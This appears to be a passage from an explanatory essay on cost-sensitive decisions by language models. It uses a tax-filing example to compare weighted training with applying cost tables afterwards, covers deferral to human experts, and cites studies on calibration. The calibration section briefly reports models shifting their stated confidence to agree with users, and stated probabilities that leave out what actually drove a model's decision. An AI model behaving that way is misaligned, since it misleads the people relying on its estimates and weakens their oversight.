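The version with equal weights showed no clear advantage. The version that weights only the worst 10% had a lower average cost score in that group than the average-limit method, but its overall average was higher and the reward model rated its answers less helpful. Its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between training runs. The version with exponentially rising weights had a clearer lead and no obvious loss of helpfulness. The cost model that judged safety was also used to train the models, so the HarmBench comparison is better evidence. Neither test measured what a harmful answer would cost anyone.

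### Risk aversion and asymmetric costs

These methods are appealing partly because people confuse asymmetric costs with risk aversion, which is a willingness to accept a higher average cost to avoid a large loss. The 3% threshold in the filing example involves no risk aversion, and an adviser still needs the cost table to find it.

Risk aversion moves the threshold once the amounts are available. Suppose a client minimises the average cost of the worst 10% of cases. If the chance p of having to file is small, "file" costs 300 dollars in all of those cases, and "do not file" costs an average of 9,700 × p / 0.1. The two are equal at p = 0.31%, so this client should file at about a tenth of the risk at which a risk-neutral client would. With the two costs swapped, the threshold rises from 97% to 99.7%. In both cases risk aversion shifts the advice away from the larger loss, and it can do so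 only because the calculation includes which loss is larger.

Now remove the amounts and count each error as 1. At a 10% chance that the client has to file, "file" is wrong in 90% of cases and "do not file" in 10%. Averaged over the worst fraction α, the results are:

- "file": 0.9 / α, or 1 if α is below 90%;
- "do not file": 0.1 / α, or 1 if α is below 10%.

No value of α makes "file" the better option. The two options are equal when α is 10% or less, and "do not file" is better otherwise. No spectral measure favors "file" either, because "do not file" dominates it when error costs are equal. However cautious a developer makes the objective, it will therefore not recover the advice that a risk-neutral adviser would give from the cost table.

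The appropriate degree of risk aversion depends on who bears the loss. A firm that reimburses thousands of clients for its mistakes can reasonably minimise its average loss, since its losses largely even out. A client with 12,000 dollars in savings has good reason to pay more to avoid a 10,000-dollar penalty. If rewards were in dollars, the adjustable α of Liu and colleagues could let one model serve both, using the same cost table but a different α for each.

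## Should costs enter in training or at the moment of decision?

Developers can leave costs out of training. The language model estimates the probability that the client has to file, and an ordinary program combines that probability with the cost table and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of split, partly because developers can then trace a bad result to the model's estimate or to the program's decision rule.

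The program can also handle a third action, such as referral to a human expert who charges 80 dollars and is always right. Let p be the probability that the client has to file. Referral costs less on average than "do not file" when 9,700 × p is above 80, so when p is above about 0.8%. It costs less on average than "file" when 300 × (1 − p) is above 80, so when p is below about 73%.

| Chance that filing is required | "File" | "Do not file" | Referral | Cheapest action |
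|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 299 dollars | 49 dollars | 80 dollars | do not file |
| 3% | 291 dollars | 291 dollars | 80 dollars | refer |
| 10% | 270 dollars | 970 dollars | 80 dollars | refer |
| 60% | 120 dollars | 5,820 dollars | 80 dollars | refer |
| 80% | 60 dollars | 7,760 dollars | 80 dollars | file |

When a price changes, the limits move but the model's probability stays the same, so nobody has to retrain anything:

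| Prices | "Do not file" below | "File" above | Action at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 73% | refer |
| Expert charges 200 dollars | 2.1% | 33% | refer |
| Expert charges 300 dollars | 3% | 3% | file |
| Missed filing costs 200 dollars | 40% | 73% | do not file |

The calculation should also include the expert's mistakes. If the expert wrongly advises 2% of clients, whether or not they have to file, referral is cheapest only when the probability that a client has to file is between 0.9% and 44%. The upper limit falls so far because referring a client who probably has to file now risks a missed filing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds that include the price of a human review and the reviewer's error rate.

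### Learning to classify and choosing how to classify

Weighted training can also produce the right advice, as it did for the weighted comparisons in the filing example. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested which approach works better. They trained neural networks to recognise conditions in chest X-rays and objects in small photographs, and in most of the experiments they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one version with these weights in the loss. They trained the other on the ordinary log loss, then multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to one.

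They judged both versions by the weighted loss, which only the first version had trained to minimise. They also measured utility, which counts correct final classifications by their weight. Adjusting afterwards had these average advantages over five training runs:

| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.22% | 2.25% |
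| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 1.40% | 0.00% |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 3.73% | 4.00% |
| Cats | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple trees | 15.4% | 0.94% |

For pneumonia, adjusting afterwards gave a lower loss at every stage of every run. The gains in utility, which is closer to what a patient cares about, were smaller and sometimes zero. For cats, the large reduction in loss barely changed the final classifications because the networks already got nearly all of them right. A third version, which ignored the weights, did significantly worse than weighted training. So including the costs seems to matter more than the stage at which they enter.

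Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks. A network has to learn which differences between images matter and then choose an output based on what it has learned. Weights give the right incentive for choosing, but they also change how much the network gains from learning each distinction.

In the filing example, a network trained with weights of 9,700 and 300 should output 96% for a client with a 40% chance of having to file, and 98% for one with a 60% chance. Because these outputs are close, telling the two clients apart reduces the weighted loss very little. With groups of equal size, separating clients at 40% from clients at 60% reduces the ordinary log loss 2.7 times as much as separating clients at 1% from clients at 5%. With the weights, it reduces the loss only 0.3 times as much.

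This shift is sensible if the adviser has only two actions and the costs never change. With a threshold of 3%, the difference between 1% and 5% changes whether a client should file, whereas clients at 40% and 60% should both file. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it might help where early learning is easy.

The shift does harm when the cost table changes. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 97%, and the network would need to separate clients at 95% from clients at 99%. Under the old weights, this reduces the loss about a seventeenth as much as separating 1% from 5%, while under ordinary log loss both reduce it equally.

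The experiments covered image classifiers with many classes, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The argument is also weaker for problems with two classes, such as the filing example. Autor and colleagues cite work on such problems by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which concluded that including costs mattered more than the stage at which they were included.

### When separation works

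Gans gives a general argument for keeping costs out of training. In his model, training determines how far a system spreads out its probabilities. More spread means more information, but limited data, limited model capacity and penalties on complexity make a wide spread harder to achieve.

Suppose half of the clients have a 1% chance of having to file and the other half have a 19% chance. A system that tells the two groups apart can advise "do not file" to the first and "file" to the second, at an average cost of 170 dollars. A system that reports 10% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the clients have to file. But the best advice it supports is "file" for everyone, at an average cost of 270 dollars. Adjusting the threshold later cannot fix this, because every client has the same score.

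Gans's separation result covers decisions about a yes-or-no outcome by anyone who maximises expected utility. It shows that, under certain conditions, training for accurate probabilities and applying costs afterwards does at least as well as training with costs. The result requires that putting costs into the loss makes extra information less valuable during training. It also requires that one of the two trained systems is at least as informative as the other on every distinction, and that the user can apply the right decision rule without effort.

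Gans shows that, for a weighted log loss whose scale is held fixed, the first condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. The weights in the filing example, scaled to average 1, are 1.94 and 0.06, so the condition fails. This fits the calculation above, in which weighting increased the relative reward for distinctions near 3%. The theorem is therefore a good argument for separation when costs vary or may change, but it doesn't prove that weighted training is always worse.

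Gans also treats RLHF as a way of building preferences into training. This helps if the reward measures what users want and their priorities stay the same. If priorities differ, a model tuned strongly towards one set gives fewer of the answers that suit another. A client facing a 500-dollar penalty, for example, has different priorities from one facing a 10,000-dollar penalty.

The alternative is to leave the starting model as it is, generate several answers, and select one using the current client's costs. The formal comparison makes this approach look better than it is because it assumes a selector that can find the best of all the answers the model might give. Real systems can generate only a few in the time a client will wait, and Gans accepts that tuning may then be better.

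Training with costs can also be better when people find probabilities hard to use. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. In his model, a more informative prediction takes more attention to process, which offsets some of its benefit. Training with costs is better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses, or if people would ignore the more informative tool altogether.

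This reversal assumes that users must use the system's output unprocessed. A developer can instead have the program apply the cost table and show the client only "file", "do not file" or "see an expert". The argument is therefore a good reason not to show clients the 10% figure alone, but a weak one for putting the costs into training.

### Are the probabilities good enough?

Near a limit, even a small error in the probability can change the advice. If a client's true chance of having to file is 2% but the model's estimate is 0.5%, the program will advise "do not file". That advice costs $194 on average, compared with $80 for a referral.

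Tuning usually makes a model's probabilities less reliable. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models before and after instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average gap between the probability a model assigned to an answer and how often such answers were right rose by 15.8 percentage points, from about 6 to 22, with the tuned models in their normal chat format. Accuracy rose by about 5 points. The gap after tuning varied widely between models, reaching 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

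This comparison covers every change between the base model and the released one, so it doesn't isolate preference tuning. Moon isolated it by comparing training stages, and found a smaller increase in overconfidence, most of which a single fitted constant removed. Preference tuning may also cause errors that a constant can't correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that RLHF can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. A client who says "I'm sure I don't have to file" could then lower the probability used to decide the advice.

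The probability a model reports depends heavily on how developers ask for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points lower for answers presented as the user's, depending on how they measured it, and calibration was better. An external program could present the model's answer as the user's by asking for the probability in a separate conversation. It should also ask before mentioning any costs, because stated payoffs can shift a model's probabilities. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned small models to answer directly, which cut this shift to between 2 and 12 percentage points beyond random variation.

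Developers can also train for calibration without using any costs. One method has the model state a probability s and penalises the squared difference between s and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − s)² + (1 − p) × s²,

which is lowest when s = p. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models trained only to be correct were the most overconfident, while rewards of this type produced good calibration. That is encouraging for separation, although the models had only a few billion parameters.

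The probability of a rare event is harder to verify. To be 95% confident that a group's chance of having to file is below 0.8%, a developer would need to see about 360 clients from that group, none of whom had to file. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), which passes difficult questions from a small model to a larger one and then to a human, calibrates confidence on 100 examples. That may be enough to verify a limit near 73%, but it is too few for one near 0.8%.

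Good calibration on average can also hide large errors in some groups. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) describes a system that classified tweets into three categories and passed uncertain ones to people. With one threshold for all languages, it classified 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets on its own and got only 37.6% of those right, which is close to chance. A threshold fitted to a few hundred Tigrinya examples sent 95% of Tigrinya tweets to people. A tax adviser could have the same problem with clients who have foreign income, for example.

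A stated probability may also leave out information the model has drawn from the case. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that the probabilities language models gave for medical diagnoses often failed to account for everything that influenced their decisions, though the failures were small for the strongest models. An external rule uses only the stated probability, so it would lose the omitted information.

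### Rules that defer by cost

Passing uncertain cases to someone else is a much older practice than language models. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces confidence-threshold rules to Chow's 1970 work. Not all such rules use costs. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, sets its threshold to keep the error rate below a target.

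A target that lets a system answer whenever it is at least 95% sure ignores monetary costs, as training for accuracy does. If there is a 4% chance that the client has to file, the system is 96% sure that they don't, so it will advise "do not file". The expected cost of that advice is 388 dollars, nearly five times the expert's fee.

A decision rule based on costs changes when the costs change. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), the best policy accepted every prediction when errors cost little, but deferred most predictions when an error cost 20 times as much as a deferral.

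The closest test of an external cost table with language models comes from Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*. A robot controlled by a language model receives an instruction, which may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and must carry it out, ask a question or refuse. The table puts the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20. Asking costs 2 if the instruction is unsafe and 1 if it is clear. If these are the only two possibilities, the robot should act only when

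1 × P(clear) > (20 − 2) × P(unsafe),

which means that it must be about 95% sure the instruction is clear. Raising the cost of an unsafe action to 100 moves this limit to 99% without any refitting.

To get the probabilities, the system asks the model to classify each instruction ten times and to score its ambiguity, feasibility and risk once. A statistical model fitted on 432 labelled household instructions combines the results. Derner tested it with three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step, and measured the average cost per instruction:

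| | Household instructions | Two new robot settings | External smart-home test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses, no costs stated | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Model chooses, costs stated in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| External cost table | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

On household instructions, the external table led to significantly lower costs than the cost prompt for all six model versions. The difference was significant for only two of the six in the new settings and two of the six on the external test. With the table, the robot carried out 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model chose without seeing the costs. But it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests.

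This is good evidence that an external rule can beat a prompt in a setting for which developers have labelled examples. The comparison isn't quite even, because the prompted models saw no labelled data and made one call per decision, while the external rule used eleven. Derner chose the final set of candidate designs after seeing test results. The costs express preferences, not measured losses. The tests used written instructions, and no robot acted on them.

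One of the failures matters directly for rare, expensive errors. The ten classifications were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting, depending on the model version. A unanimous vote can't distinguish 95% confidence from 99.9%, and two of the six versions never carried out a clear instruction under a rule based only on votes. The separate scores fixed this. Similarly, a tax adviser that estimated probabilities from ten sampled answers couldn't tell 0.5% from 3%.

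### Which actions, and whose prices?

The robot has three possible actions, but the answer to a client who asks how to handle freelance income could contain a dozen recommendations, some of which depend on others. A program can't compare expected costs until someone has listed the options.

One solution is to treat the answer as a single unit. Gans notes that many deployed systems already contain a model that scores whether an answer is acceptable, and a rule that decides whether to show it, generate another, or send it to a person. The program then has only a few actions to choose from, but a single score doesn't distinguish cheap errors from expensive ones. Suppose one answer has a 5% chance of a formatting slip that costs 3 dollars and a separate 1% chance of a missed filing. It is acceptable about 94% of the time, but its expected cost is 97 dollars. Another answer has a 20% chance of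 the formatting slip and no other risk, so it is acceptable only 80% of the time, but its expected cost is 60 cents. To choose correctly, the program needs the probability and cost of each serious kind of error. Developers could supply these for standard tax questions, but probably not for every question a client might ask.

Somebody also has to set the costs. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) observes that research on deferral mostly assumes the costs of experts are known or easy to obtain, and *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* leaves all costs for the people who deploy the system to set. Setting a cost is easy for a tax form but much harder for a late cancer diagnosis, as the survey of general practitioners in England showed.

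Rough prices are often enough, though. At a 10% chance of having to file, the 80-dollar referral is the cheapest action as long as a missed filing costs more than 800 dollars and a needless filing costs more than 89. A client who doesn't know whether the penalty is 5,000 or 50,000 dollars gets the same advice either way. At a 1% chance, the advice depends on whether a missed filing costs more or less than 8,000 dollars, so the program should prompt the client for the penalty before recommending anything.

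A program can easily detect an empty cell in a cost table, but clients usually describe their circumstances in sentences, so a language model has to extract the amounts and detect any that are missing. Yamin and colleagues trained small models for this and built a system in which one model checks for missing costs and passes only complete cases to a second model that makes the decision. For five of the six models they tested, the system handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly, as judged by the system's own probabilities.

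Their results also suggest leaving the final calculation to a program. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions when the prompt described the payoffs in a type of wording absent from training. A program given the correct amounts applies the same formula however the client described them.
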